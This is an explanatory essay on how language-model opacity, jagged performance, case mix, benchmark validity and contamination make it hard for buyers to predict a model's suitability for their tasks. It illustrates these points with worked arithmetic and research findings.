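# How opacity makes it hard to predict a language model's quality and suitability for a task

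## What is opaque about a language model, and what a buyer needs to forecast

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on text. Billions of learned numbers, called weights, determine its behaviour, and nobody wrote them by hand. The same model may summarise contracts, answer customers' letters and write software, and an organisation paying for access wants to know beforehand which of these jobs it will do well. An engineer can judge much of a bridge's suitability from its drawings, but nobody can yet judge a language model in a similar way. Anyone can see the model's inputs and outputs, but nobody can see, in a usable form, why a given input leads to a given output. This is called opacity, and an opaque system is often called a black box.

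A language model can succeed at hard tasks and fail at ones that people judge easier, a pattern known as jagged performance. This unevenness makes opacity a bigger problem for buyers, who therefore forecast from indirect evidence such as published scores, the vendor's documents and trials on sample work. How useful that evidence is depends on what information is hidden and from whom.

### From text to output

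*Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), a study of what AI systems can learn from a network's weights, describes a small network that illustrates the steps. The network predicts the next character of a text and is a transformer, the general design behind most large commercial models.

The program first replaces each character with a list of 384 numbers. Four blocks then revise these lists in turn, each in two stages. In the first stage, attention, the network compares the list at each position with the lists at that position and before it, and mixes in information from those that match. From each list it computes a shorter "query" q and "key" k of 64 numbers, and the share that position j contributes is

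share of j = exp(q·k_j / 8) / (sum of exp(q·k_m / 8) over all permitted positions m),

where 8 is the square root of 64. Six such comparisons run side by side in every block. In the second stage the network stretches each list to 1,536 numbers, bends them through a fixed curve and shrinks the result back to 384. After the last block, a final layer converts the list at the last position into a probability for every possible next character. The program picks one, appends it to the text and starts again. Large models work with words and pieces of words instead of characters, and with far more and wider blocks.

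All of this is arithmetic, and anyone who has the file can follow every multiplication. But the four blocks alone contain about seven million weights, and none of them is labeled. Training started with arbitrary numbers and repeatedly adjusted them to give a higher probability to the character that actually came next. Budding (2025) explains in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that the result is a highly complex function whose representations are distributed across the network, so one cannot simply look inside to find out how it works.

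Some developers publish their models' weights. A buyer who downloads them gets a very long list of numbers, and different lists can produce the same behaviour. *How Much Weight Can Your LLM Bench?* (2026), a set of tasks built on 14 public models, disguises each model by randomly shuffling its internal units, which reorders the weights without changing what the model computes. Success at a job also depends on the job's inputs and on what the buyer counts as success, which the weights don't include.

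A machine can extract some information from the file. In November 2026 Takehi and colleagues reported that GPT-6 Astra, a model from OpenAI, could tell from the raw weights of small networks what they had been trained to do. In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) planted a known relationship between laboratory values and death in data on simulated patients with bleeding around the brain. They trained networks on the data and asked GPT-6 Astra to find the relationship. Given only the weights, the model found it in all 12 runs on networks of 353 weights. At 3,457 weights, it found a relationship involving two laboratory values in only one run of three. With a tool for running calculations, it succeeded in all 39 runs, on networks of up to 38,401 weights.

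The more telling result is that black-box access, which only lets the user send inputs and read outputs, did as well as white-box access in these experiments. White-box access also lets the user inspect the weights and the activations, the numbers a network computes while processing a particular input. Trying the network on well-chosen inputs was enough, and a buyer can do that without the weights. These were tiny networks with a single planted relationship, so the result does not carry over directly to a model with billions of weights. Harder tests of weight reading come no closer to the buyer's question. *WeightBench* (2026), which covers networks of up to seven billion weights, includes tasks such as identifying the environment in which a network trained or the concept that a later round of training taught it. An agent could complete all of these tasks without knowing whether the model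 handles insurance claims well.

### Who cannot see what

In a 2016 article on machine-learning algorithms, Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity that affect different people: deliberate secrecy, lack of technical expertise, and the scale and form of what an algorithm has learned.

Secrecy is a problem for the buyer but not the developer. Vendors commonly withhold the weights, the training data and the records of their own tests, though a contract or a disclosure law could change that. Lack of expertise is also mostly the buyer's problem, and the buyer can hire an expert. A model's scale and form make it opaque to everyone, including the developer's own researchers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), which synthesised the evidence with the help of more than 100 experts, says that how general-purpose models acquire capabilities and behave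 is "often difficult to predict, even for developers" (quoted in Computer Weekly, *Second ever international AI safety report published*).

A model can be opaque simply because its owner keeps it secret. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, discusses COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Experts designed it by hand, and its documentation suggests that people could interpret it if the company published it. Publishing a language model would end the secrecy but not the larger difficulty of understanding its mechanism. Secrecy still puts the buyer at a disadvantage, because a developer with years of test results and failure reports has more to forecast from, even if it understands the mechanism no better than the buyer does.

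Philosophers define opacity more exactly. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all the elements of the process that are relevant to knowledge. The process is *essentially* opaque if the person, given human nature, could never know them all. Humphreys was writing about computer simulations, whose calculations are too fast and intricate for any human to check one by one.

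A language model is opaque in a further way. Scientists who simulate a climate write the equations themselves, and each variable stands for something, such as temperature or pressure, whereas nobody chose what the numbers inside a language model stand for. According to *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), Humphreys later called this feature of deep neural networks "representational opacity", meaning that no one can tell how the network represents the thing it deals with. It is unsettled whether that makes language models essentially opaque or only opaque for now. *Do Large Language Models (Really) Need Statistical Foundations?* (2025) predicts that they will remain black boxes for the foreseeable future, partly because several different designs perform about equally well, which makes a simple underlying law unlikely. Researchers who study the models'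 mechanisms work on the assumption that they can be explained.

For a buyer, the useful part of Humphreys' definition is the word "relevant". Kästner and Crook (2024) adopt the definition in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* and point out that what counts as relevant depends on the interests of the person asking. A researcher may want to know the whole mechanism, but a buyer wants to know which cases will go wrong and how badly. It is at least possible to know this without understanding how the system works.

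### Quality, suitability, reliability and predictability

Asking whether a model is "good" runs several questions together. Take a firm that wants a model to read invoices.

*Quality* is how well the model performs on a stated set of tasks, such as extracting the right total from 96 of 100 invoices. *Suitability* is how well its abilities and failures fit what a given job demands and tolerates. A 4% error rate may suit a firm whose accountants reconcile every payment afterwards, but may be ruinous for one that pays automatically. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with software tools. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, because a person reviews its work, but unacceptable when it runs by itself.

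*Reliability* means consistent behavior. A model should give the same total for the same invoice tomorrow, and rewording the instruction should not change it. Rabanser and colleagues measure one part of this by running each task five times. If p is the share of runs that succeed, the task scores (2p − 1)². Five successes score 1 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, so a model that always fails counts as perfectly consistent. Across the 15 models they tested, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, accuracy improved considerably but reliability improved only slightly.

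*Predictability* is how well someone can say in advance on which cases the model will succeed, as distinct from how often it succeeds. Rabanser and colleagues treat it as a component of reliability and measure it through the agent's own stated confidence. A buyer has reason to keep it apart, since a useful forecast could equally come from a clerk's rule of thumb or a separate statistical model. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines it in this wider way. Fix a family F of permitted predictors, for instance all simple formulas that use two features of a case. Unpredictability is then the smallest average error that any member of the family can achieve:

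Q = minimum over f in F of the average of (f(case) − v)²,

where v is 1 if the system succeeds on the case and 0 if it fails, and f(case) is the forecast probability of success. (The definition allows other scoring rules; this one is the Brier score.) Suppose a model succeeds 70% of the time and nothing distinguishes the successes beforehand. The best available forecast is 0.7 for every case, and Q is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Suppose instead that the failures are exactly the invoices in Portuguese. A predictor that checks the language gets every case right, and Q is zero. Quality is 70% both times.

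*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving systems, all with the same average performance of 62.5%. One system's performance depends on how winding the road is and another's depends on the fog, so an operator can forecast each of them well from one measurement. Forecasting the next two requires both measurements, and no simple formula works for the last two. With either of the first two, the operator can mark out the conditions in which to expect the system to work, which the paper calls a validity envelope, and keep the car at home otherwise.

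This is why a system with more errors can be the better purchase. Rabanser and colleagues borrow a principle from aviation and nuclear engineering: a system that fails in expected ways is better than one that fails rarely but unpredictably. How far this holds depends on costs. In an invented example, system A misreads 1,000 of 10,000 invoices, all the handwritten ones and no others, while system B misreads 400, with no pattern to the errors.

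| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in 10,000 invoices | 1,000 | 400 |
| Where they fall | All the handwritten invoices, and no others | Anywhere |
| Invoices a clerk must check to catch every error | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Errors that remain if nobody checks | 1,000 | 400 |

If an uncorrected error costs more than two and a half times as much as a check, A is cheaper, because 1,000 checks cost less than 400 errors. Below that ratio, B is cheaper, and the buyer does best to leave its errors uncorrected. The example also assumes that someone can recognise a handwritten invoice at almost no cost, which is not true of all difficult cases. Predictability has no value by itself, since a system that always fails is perfectly predictable.

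### Whether testing can stand in for understanding

A buyer may be able to forecast a language model's results without understanding how it works. Scientists sometimes deliberately treat a model as a black box when its details do not matter for their purposes, as *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) notes. For much of its history, medicine has also relied on treatments that doctors could not explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it works. Lithium has steadied patients' moods for half a century, and the reason is still uncertain. Theories that seemed good, meanwhile, have led doctors to harm patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would prevent a cancer's return, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false.

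Defenders of opaque systems argue from such cases that the best basis for a prediction depends on how well people understand the causes. Where they understand them thoroughly, as in structural engineering, an explanation is an excellent basis. Where their understanding is patchy, a careful trial is better than a plausible story. On this view, requiring every system to be explainable would force doctors to reject a more accurate tool if it couldn't be explained, which would harm their patients. But a trial supports predictions only about the use it tested. One neural network ranked pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. The ranking was correct because hospitals sent asthmatics straight to intensive care. It accurately forecast deaths under normal practice, but using it to decide who could do without intensive care could have killed people.

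Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that high-stakes decisions should use models that people can follow from the start. For structured data, meaning tables with meaningful columns, Rudin finds that simple models often predict as well as complex ones, contrary to the usual objection. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. A machine-learning program produced an alternative with three rules, which predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On records from Broward County, Florida, the two had similar rates of correct and false alarms. Using more factors also creates more chances for data-entry errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, more than half of the 130-factor forms will contain at least one mistake.

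Rudin expects such alternatives to exist because a finite set of data usually permits many different models of nearly equal accuracy, and a large and varied collection of good models is likely to include a simple one. Rudin does not consider attaching an explanation to a black box a substitute. An explanation that matches the black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and one that always matched it would make the black box unnecessary. Rudin concludes that nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions where an interpretable model does equally well.

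The two sides disagree mainly about whether making a model interpretable reduces its accuracy. If it doesn't, the medical argument gives no reason to prefer the opaque system. Rudin's evidence comes from tabular data and, more tentatively, from image recognition. It doesn't cover tasks such as drafting a letter or summarising a contract, which no short list of rules can do. So a lender considering a language model for credit records should first try a simple scoring formula, which may do as well and which a rejected applicant can dispute. A firm with a large volume of correspondence to process has no such alternative and has to rely on testing the model.

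Tests suffice only if the product in use is the same as the one tested. Aspirin meets this condition because every tablet contains the same molecule, but a language model may not, because a vendor can alter a model that runs on its own servers.

The test cases must also represent the cases the model will handle in use. Rudin cites a network for reading chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which describes the equipment rather than the patient's lungs. Such a network may score well on images from the hospitals that supplied its data but badly once the machines change. The new images would be out of distribution, meaning they come from a different mix of cases than those used for training or testing.

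The buyer also needs enough trials to check that the error rate is low enough for the job. If a model handles 300 independent, representative cases without a mistake, the buyer can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 1%. In general, the upper bound after a faultless run is roughly three divided by the number of trials. A 1% bound is ample for sorting mail, but some standards are far too strict to verify by testing alone. Rabanser and colleagues cite the American aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which would take some three billion hours of faultless flying to confirm. Language models are usually not that dangerous, but *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) observes that the harm from agents' failures is often very uneven, with most failures benign and a few catastrophic. A trial large enough to estimate the average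 error rate accurately can easily include none of the catastrophic failures.

Knowledge of mechanism would help most where these conditions fail. It gives grounds for extrapolating to untried cases, as an engineer can work out how a bridge will behave under a load it has never carried. Kästner and Crook argue that developers need such knowledge because the range of possible inputs is too vast to test exhaustively. Their example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When someone sticks a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability testing had not revealed this problem. Researchers who studied the inside of the network found units that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which gives reason to expect trouble with any labelled object, including those no one has tested. A warehouse that wanted to sort parcels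 with CLIP would learn from this that printed words are a hazard, but it would still have to test CLIP on its own parcels to find out how many it would missort.

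## Why a good average score can hide poor results on the buyer's cases

Suppose a vendor tests a model on 1,000 customer letters. The model handles 98% of the 800 type A letters correctly, but only 58% of the 200 type B letters. That makes 784 + 116 = 900 correct results, so the vendor can truthfully advertise a score of 90%. If a buyer's letters are 40% type A and 60% type B, the same model will handle only 0.4 × 98% + 0.6 × 58% = 74% of them correctly.

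An average score is a weighted sum. If w₁ is the share of cases of type 1 and a₁ is the model's accuracy on that type, and so on for the other types, then

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + …

The vendor's test fixes one set of shares and the buyer's work fixes another. With two types, the scores differ by the change in the share of type B times the accuracy gap between the types, which here is 0.4 × 40 = 16 points. A model with no gap would score the same on any mix, and it could be the better purchase despite a lower advertised score:

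| | Uneven model | Even model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on type A | 98% | 88% |
| Accuracy on type B | 58% | 88% |
| Score on the vendor's mix (80% A, 20% B) | 90% | 88% |
| Score on the buyer's mix (40% A, 60% B) | 74% | 88% |

The buyer can recalculate the average for its own mix of cases only if the vendor publishes accuracy by type. A buyer who knows only the 90% average and the 80:20 split can conclude very little. The model might be perfect on type A and right half the time on type B, which would give this buyer 70%. Or it might be perfect on type B and 87.5% accurate on type A, which would give 95%.

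Even a published breakdown of the score helps only if it separates the cases the model handles well from those it handles badly. People tend to sort tasks by how hard they find them, which is a poor guide when a model can fail at tasks people find easy and do well on ones they find hard.

### Tasks that look equally hard

The best-known evidence comes from an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) report it in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, which first circulated as a working paper in 2023. Each consultant first did a baseline task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4 (OpenAI's leading model at the time), or with GPT-4 and some training in prompting it.

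About half the consultants developed an idea for a new shoe through 18 small tasks, such as dividing up the market and drafting a press release. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks than those without it and worked 25.1% faster. Human graders scored their answers about 5.8 out of 10 on average, compared with 4.4 for the other group.

The other half had to advise a fictional company on which of its brands had the most growth potential. The spreadsheet they received looked complete, but interviews with company insiders contained details that changed the answer. Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants chose the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those using GPT-4 and 60% of those who had both GPT-4 and the training. Graders who did not know the right answer found the AI-assisted recommendations more coherent and persuasive, even when the recommendations were wrong. A firm that judged a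 pilot by how well the reports read would have wrongly concluded that GPT-4 improved the consultants' work on this task.

Both assignments were realistic consulting work of comparable complexity, but the researchers designed the brand task to be hard for GPT-4 and adjusted it over several rounds of pretesting. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary professional work includes such tasks and that professionals can fail to notice them, but not how common they are. It also measured people working with a model, not the model alone. GPT-4 is long out of date, and a current model might well solve the brand case.

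### Easy questions, repeated and varied

Current models still show the pattern. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 of them on 544 questions that are easy for people. One question is about how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that have different names, a different order of clauses or a different picture. The researchers, who work at Google, kept a question only if at least one of a panel of models had got it wrong at least once. They also had four people try each original, and kept it only if at least three answered correctly.

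Each model answered every question six times, without tools. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then estimated how often a model would get a whole family right, with four tries at each of its four questions and no mistake in any of the 16. If c of the six answers to a question are correct, the chance that four answers drawn from the six are all correct is

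(number of ways to choose 4 from c) / (number of ways to choose 4 from 6).

A question with five correct answers out of six scores 5/15, or one third. The family's score is its four questions' scores multiplied together, so one wrong answer in 24 lowers it from 1 to one third. On this measure, the five best models averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

Part of the drop occurs because a long run of successes is less likely than a single success. If a model that is right 97% of the time failed at random, it would get 16 answers in a row right only 61% of the time. The real scores are much higher because failures cluster on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and the rest from questions that it sometimes got right. A buyer can discover a consistent failure with one trial, but if a model gets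 a question wrong one time in six, the buyer will miss the problem in a single trial 83% of the time.

The models also had different weak spots from people. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the easiest kinds of question for people but among the hardest for the models. Across 19 kinds of question, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, so the models tended to do worse on the kinds that people did better on. (People and models answered partly different sets of questions, so only the rankings can be compared, not the scores.) A buyer who relied on an intuitive sense of difficulty would therefore have tended to expect good results on the kinds of question where the models did worse.

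Success on one question was also weak evidence of success on closely related ones. Among the 12 best models, most of the families with any failure (61% to 85%, depending on the model) had failures on just one question, and the model got the other three right on every try. A model that simply lacked a skill should have failed on several questions in a family. Different models often failed on the same question. In one family about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, which produced 78 failures in 108 tries, while the other three questions together produced 11. A buyer who has seen a model read one sample form correctly therefore has limited assurance that it will read a slightly different form correctly. Having a second model check the first is also a weaker safeguard than it seems if both tend to fail on the same cases.

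The researchers selected questions that models had got wrong, so these figures don't estimate error rates in everyday use. They also don't show that people are more reliable than models. The human testers scored 90.8% on a single try at the original questions, which is lower than the best models' scores, and nobody measured how consistent people would be over 16 tries.

### A theory of uneven reliability

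Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, works out mathematically how unevenness of this kind should affect the decision to use a model. Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, imagines all tasks laid out along a line, with similar tasks close together. The correct answer to each task is a number that drifts randomly from one point on the line to the next (a Brownian motion), so answers tend to differ more the further apart two tasks are. At randomly scattered points, the AI has the correct answer. For any task in between, it makes the best estimate it can from the nearest known point on each side. If the task lies at distance d into a gap of length X, the expected squared error is

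error = d(X − d) / X.

This is zero at both ends of the gap, reaches X/4 in the middle, and averages X/6 over the gap. The AI is therefore weakest in wide gaps.

In Gans's model, using the AI on a task is worth 1 − error/q to the user, and not using it is worth 0. Here q is the amount of error at which the AI stops being worth using, and it is small when mistakes are serious or hard to check. Gans models opacity by assuming that users may know how good the AI is overall but can't see its error on the task in front of them.

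Averages mislead here because a wide gap contains more tasks than a narrow one. Gans compares the line to a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres, and whose long spans are dangerous. The average span is 5 metres, but a person crossing the bridge walks 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average length of the span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. If the safety limit is 6 metres, the bridge passes when judged by its average span, but not when the average is weighted by the distance walked on each span.

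The distortion is larger when the known points are scattered randomly. If there are λ known points per unit of length, the average gap is 1/λ, but the gap around a randomly chosen task averages 2/λ. The average error over tasks is 1/(3λ), twice the 1/(6λ) that a test with one question from each gap would give. A user who can't tell which tasks the AI does well should adopt it only if q is at least 1/(3λ). A manager who trusts the test will adopt it once q reaches 1/(6λ), so if q is between those values, the staff who use the AI lose on average.

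This is the same calculation as for case mix, with gaps in place of types of letter. The test weights every gap equally, even though more of the work falls in the wide ones. The direction of the error depends on the assumption that tasks fall evenly along the line. A buyer with mostly common, well-documented tasks might get better results than such a test suggests. This calculation does not show which tasks published tests actually sample.

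Gans then supposes that the user can see the error on each task before deciding whether to use the AI, and so hands over only the tasks whose error is below q. The AI now has some value however few points it knows, because some tasks will always lie close to one of them. When q = 1/(3λ), using the AI on every task is worth nothing on average. By Gans's formulas, a user who can see the errors would hand over about six tasks in ten and gain about 0.34 per task, averaged over all tasks, where 1 is the value of a perfect answer. A check that revealed the error would therefore be worth paying for if it cost less than about a third of that value per task.

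Predicting where a model will fail helps a buyer most when the model is almost good enough, or only just good enough, to use on everything. If the model is much worse, the buyer gains less from choosing the right tasks for it, and if it is much better, there are fewer bad tasks to avoid.

Users have to learn by trial which tasks a model does well. Gans shows that this can be quick in a narrow, repetitive workflow and slow when tasks vary in many ways. Cautious users who stop giving a model a certain kind of task will also not notice when a new version has become good at it.

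The theory is deliberately simple, and its numbers illustrate a mechanism rather than describe any product. Real tasks don't lie along a line, and a language model's wrong answers are not always close to the right one.

### Gaps in coverage and other causes

In Gans's theory, all error comes from gaps in what the AI has learned. If that were true of real models, a buyer who knew what a model had trained on could find many of its weak spots. In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Tsiokos (2026) looks for other causes, using an artificial two-layer task whose correct output is always known exactly.

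In each round, a small neural network receives a board with four masses placed in five slots. The lower layer of the task is to add up the mass in each slot. The upper layer is to predict whether the slot 1 total on the next board will be low, medium or high. The probabilities of these three outcomes depend on a hidden switch. They are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 when the switch is off, and 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 when it is on. A high total in slot 1 turns the switch on, a low total turns it off, and a medium total leaves it unchanged. To predict well, the network must total slot 1 correctly and keep track of the switch across rounds, but it can ignore the other four slots.

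Tsiokos trained networks on the prediction alone, then examined what they had learned about the totals using a probe, a small classifier trained on a network's activations to read out a property. After training, a probe could read the slot 1 total on 97% to 98% of boards. It could read the totals of the other slots on only 5% to 10%, down from 24% to 37% before training. The networks had learned the totals unevenly, according to which ones the prediction required.

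The average prediction error was less than a thirtieth of the limit Tsiokos set for a pass. Yet on some specially built sequences of boards, the predicted probabilities were off by about 0.25, as much as if the network had mixed up the two states of the switch. In a later set of networks, Tsiokos checked all 24,435 possible boards for signs that the network had put slot 1 in the wrong category. Three training runs produced 58, 328 and 87 such errors. More than 90% of them occurred on boards whose totals were within one unit of the boundary between two categories, although such boards make up less than 4% of all possible boards.

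Gaps in the training data cannot explain everything, because some failures changed when the data stayed the same:

- Tsiokos trained some networks to output the totals as well as the prediction. Feeding those learned totals into the part that makes the prediction cut the number of misread boards by a factor of between 1.3 and 17.
- When Tsiokos supplied the exact totals, the format mattered. With a separate input for every possible value, the networks misread at most 2 boards. With the same totals as scaled numbers, they misread between 10 and 317.
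- Further training could destroy a skill. After a single update aimed only at the prediction, networks that had computed every total correctly got just 13, 2 and 11 boards right out of a sample of 128.

A network may contain the right information and fail to use it, or learn a skill and lose it in later training. If large models fail in these ways too, even a buyer with a complete list of the training data could not work out from it where the failures are.

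It is uncertain whether Tsiokos's results apply to commercial language models. The networks had about 40,000 weights, while a commercial model has billions, and they used a recurrent design instead of a transformer. Tsiokos studied one family of artificial tasks with three training runs per condition, and the results often differed widely between runs. The constructed sequences show that failures exist, but not how often they would occur in normal use.

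The networks' task also required only one of the five totals, whereas many skills are of some use to a model trained on a vast range of text. One of Tsiokos's variations suggests that this difference matters. When the prediction could depend on any of the slots, a probe could read all five totals on 88% to 95% of boards. Researchers also can't easily repeat the experiment on a large model, because they rarely know which intermediate steps a task requires. Tsiokos says the extension to larger systems has yet to be tested.

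Kelly and colleagues observed something similar in models' written output. They found 132 cases in which a model made a mistake while carrying out a simple procedure on text, mostly among the smallest models. In 42 of them, the model worked out the correct result step by step and then wrote down a different final answer. The similarity is only suggestive, because a model's written steps may not match its internal computation.

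### What better models remove

In Gans's theory, a better AI has more known points. Doubling their number on the bridge shortens the spans from 2 and 8 metres to 1 and 4. The average error halves, but the user still covers 80% of the distance on the longer spans. This kind of improvement reduces the error but leaves it just as uneven in relative terms.

That follows from assuming that the new points fall in the same random pattern as the old ones. A developer can do better by targeting the weak spots. The benefit of a point placed in the middle of a gap grows with the square of the gap's width, so it is 16 times as great in an 8-metre gap as in a 2-metre one. On a test with one question per gap, both points would earn the same credit, so the developer would have little reason to prefer the wide gap.

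The scores from Humanity's First Exam allow a rough comparison with real models. The table shows how often two pairs of successive models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, got all 16 answers in a family right.

| Type of question | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and following procedures | 92.5% | 98.3% | 70.8% | 83.3% |
| Reasoning and language | 88.9% | 88.9% | 81.5% | 83.3% |
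| Space and position | 84.0% | 90.1% | 33.4% | 74.3% |
| Vision | 73.9% | 90.2% | 30.5% | 62.4% |

In both pairs, the gap between mathematics and vision roughly halved, from 19 points to 8 for OpenAI's models and from 40 to 21 for Anthropic's. But the ratio between the failure rates did not shrink in the same way. The share of families that GPT-6 Astra failed was 3.5 times as large in vision as in mathematics, and for GPT-6.2 Astra it was nearly six times as large. For Claude Fable, the ratio stayed a little above two. These ratios are imprecise because there were only 40 mathematics families and 51 vision families, but they fit the idea that overall error falls faster than the relative differences in error between kinds of task.

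Whether the gap in points or the ratio of failure rates matters more depends on the buyer. The effect of a different case mix on the average score depends on the gap. A buyer who moves 40% of the work from mathematics to vision loses about 7 points with GPT-6 Astra but only 3 with GPT-6.2 Astra, so the mix matters less with the newer model. The ratio matters more to a buyer for whom every failure is expensive. If all of that buyer's work is visual and they use the mathematics score to budget for failures, the budget will still be several times too small with the newer model.

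Some models can also reason for longer before they answer, which reduces some weaknesses far more than others. Raising the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high increased its mathematics score from 55.1% to 97.5%, but its vision score only from 66.8% to 69.9%. Visual perception errors made up 73% of the wrong answers in the study. A firm that wants a model to read diagrams may therefore gain little by paying for longer reasoning. A score from an expensive, high-effort setting is also a poor guide to performance at a cheaper, low-effort one. Over all the questions, GPT-6.2 Astra got whole families right 92.4% of the time at its highest tested effort and 74.3% at low effort.

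Models also improve unevenly from one version to the next. Between Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2, the score for questions about space and position rose by 41 points, while the score for reasoning and language rose by 2. A buyer who had tested the older version on each type of question could not have estimated the newer version's scores by adding the same improvement to each.

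## What vendors' scores and documents reveal

A buyer who wants to recalculate a score for its own mix of cases needs figures that usually only the vendor has. Buyers therefore tend to start with the vendor's benchmark scores, a document describing the model, any disclosures the law requires from the developer, and written answers to their questions. This material is easy to collect, and a buyer can use it to rule out a model in an afternoon. A radiology clinic, for example, doesn't need to try a model that can't read images or whose terms of use forbid medical work. It is harder to establish from this material that a model is suitable, because nearly all of it concerns tasks that someone other than the buyer chose.

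### Whether a test measures what its name says

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items for scoring and comparing models, and its name is usually broader than its contents. GSM8K, for instance, is a benchmark of multi-step mathematical reasoning, but the model answers school word problems and a program checks whether each final answer exactly matches the stored one. Construct validity is the degree to which such a score supports a claim about the named ability. The idea comes from psychological testing, where it applies to traits that can't be measured directly, such as personality.

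In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed how benchmark designers handle this problem. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences from 2018 to 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model screened out all but 522. Twenty-nine experts went through the remainder, kept the 445 papers that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one, and answered 21 questions about each.

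| Feature of the benchmark | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| States a definition of the ability | 78.2% |
| Presents evidence of its own validity | 53.4% |
| Reuses data from existing benchmarks | 42.6% |
| Compares results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Consists only of artificial tasks | 28.5% |
| Picks at least some items at random from a defined range of tasks | 17.1% |
| Reports statistical uncertainty or significance tests | 16.0% |
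| Uses complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Random selection of questions matters to a buyer because a benchmark score is an average, weighted by how many questions of each kind the benchmark contains. Without random selection, those weights may depend on whatever material the designers had to hand. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with on paper, so a high score is weak evidence that a model can do a lender's interest calculations, where the numbers are rarely so convenient.

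The lack of uncertainty estimates makes small leads hard to interpret. On a test of 500 questions, a score of 90% has a margin of error of about 2.6 points either way, so a one-point lead over another model may be luck.

The review's counts depend on judgement. When a second expert went through 46 of the papers, the average agreement was 0.52, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The counts also cover academic benchmarks up to 2024, whereas vendors quote a small selection of benchmarks, including newer ones.

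A vendor's table can still show the same weakness. Anthropic's page *Claude Fable 5.2* labels two benchmarks "knowledge work". One of them, AA-Briefcase, has two kinds of score. The table below compares Fable 5.2 with another model on Anthropic's list.

| "Knowledge work" score | Claude Fable 5.2 | Other model |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase, rubric | 66.1% | 61.2% |
| AA-Briefcase, Elo rating | 1785 | 1800 |
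| Remote Labor Index | 41.3% | 21.3% |

A rubric is a checklist of what a good answer should contain. An Elo rating comes from head-to-head comparisons, as in chess, and a lead of 15 points means winning about 52% of them. Fable 5.2 is modestly ahead, slightly behind or nearly twice as good, depending on which measure of "knowledge work" the buyer reads. The rubric is more useful to a firm that wants its reports to cover every required point, and the Elo rating to one that wants readers to prefer its reports.

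### Questions the model has already seen

A model may do well on a test because the questions and answers were in its training data. This is contamination, and it has the same arithmetic as an unfavourable mix of cases. If c is the share of test items that the model saw in training, m is its accuracy on those items and a is its accuracy on new ones, then

score = c × m + (1 − c) × a.

Suppose the vendor reports 90% accuracy and the model gets every familiar item right. If 30% of the items were familiar, its accuracy on new ones is (90 − 30)/70, or about 86%. If 60% were familiar, it is (90 − 60)/40, or 75%. A buyer's invoices have probably never been online, so the buyer needs to know the accuracy on new items, which nobody can calculate without an estimate of the share that were familiar.

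*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that none of the 13 companies it assessed adequately disclosed the overlap between training data and test items. Bean and colleagues point out that this overlap, called contamination, is more likely when a benchmark reuses old material, as more than two-fifths of the benchmarks in their review did. Scores deserve more trust when the test questions are private or newer than the model's training data.

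### The settings behind a score

A commercial model's performance varies with its settings. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Claude Fable 5 has five levels of reasoning effort, can use software tools and can split work among several agents running in parallel. Counting tools and parallel agents only as on or off gives up to 20 configurations, each of which could have its own score, price and response time.

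Anthropic labels many of its scores with the conditions of the test. The Remote Labor Index score for Fable 5.2 is for "high effort", one exam score is "with tools" and a chart-reading score is "no tools". Unless otherwise noted, the scores for its recent models are with safeguards on, which suits a buyer whose product will have the same safeguards. For a buyer who plans to run the model without tools, a score obtained with tools is closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

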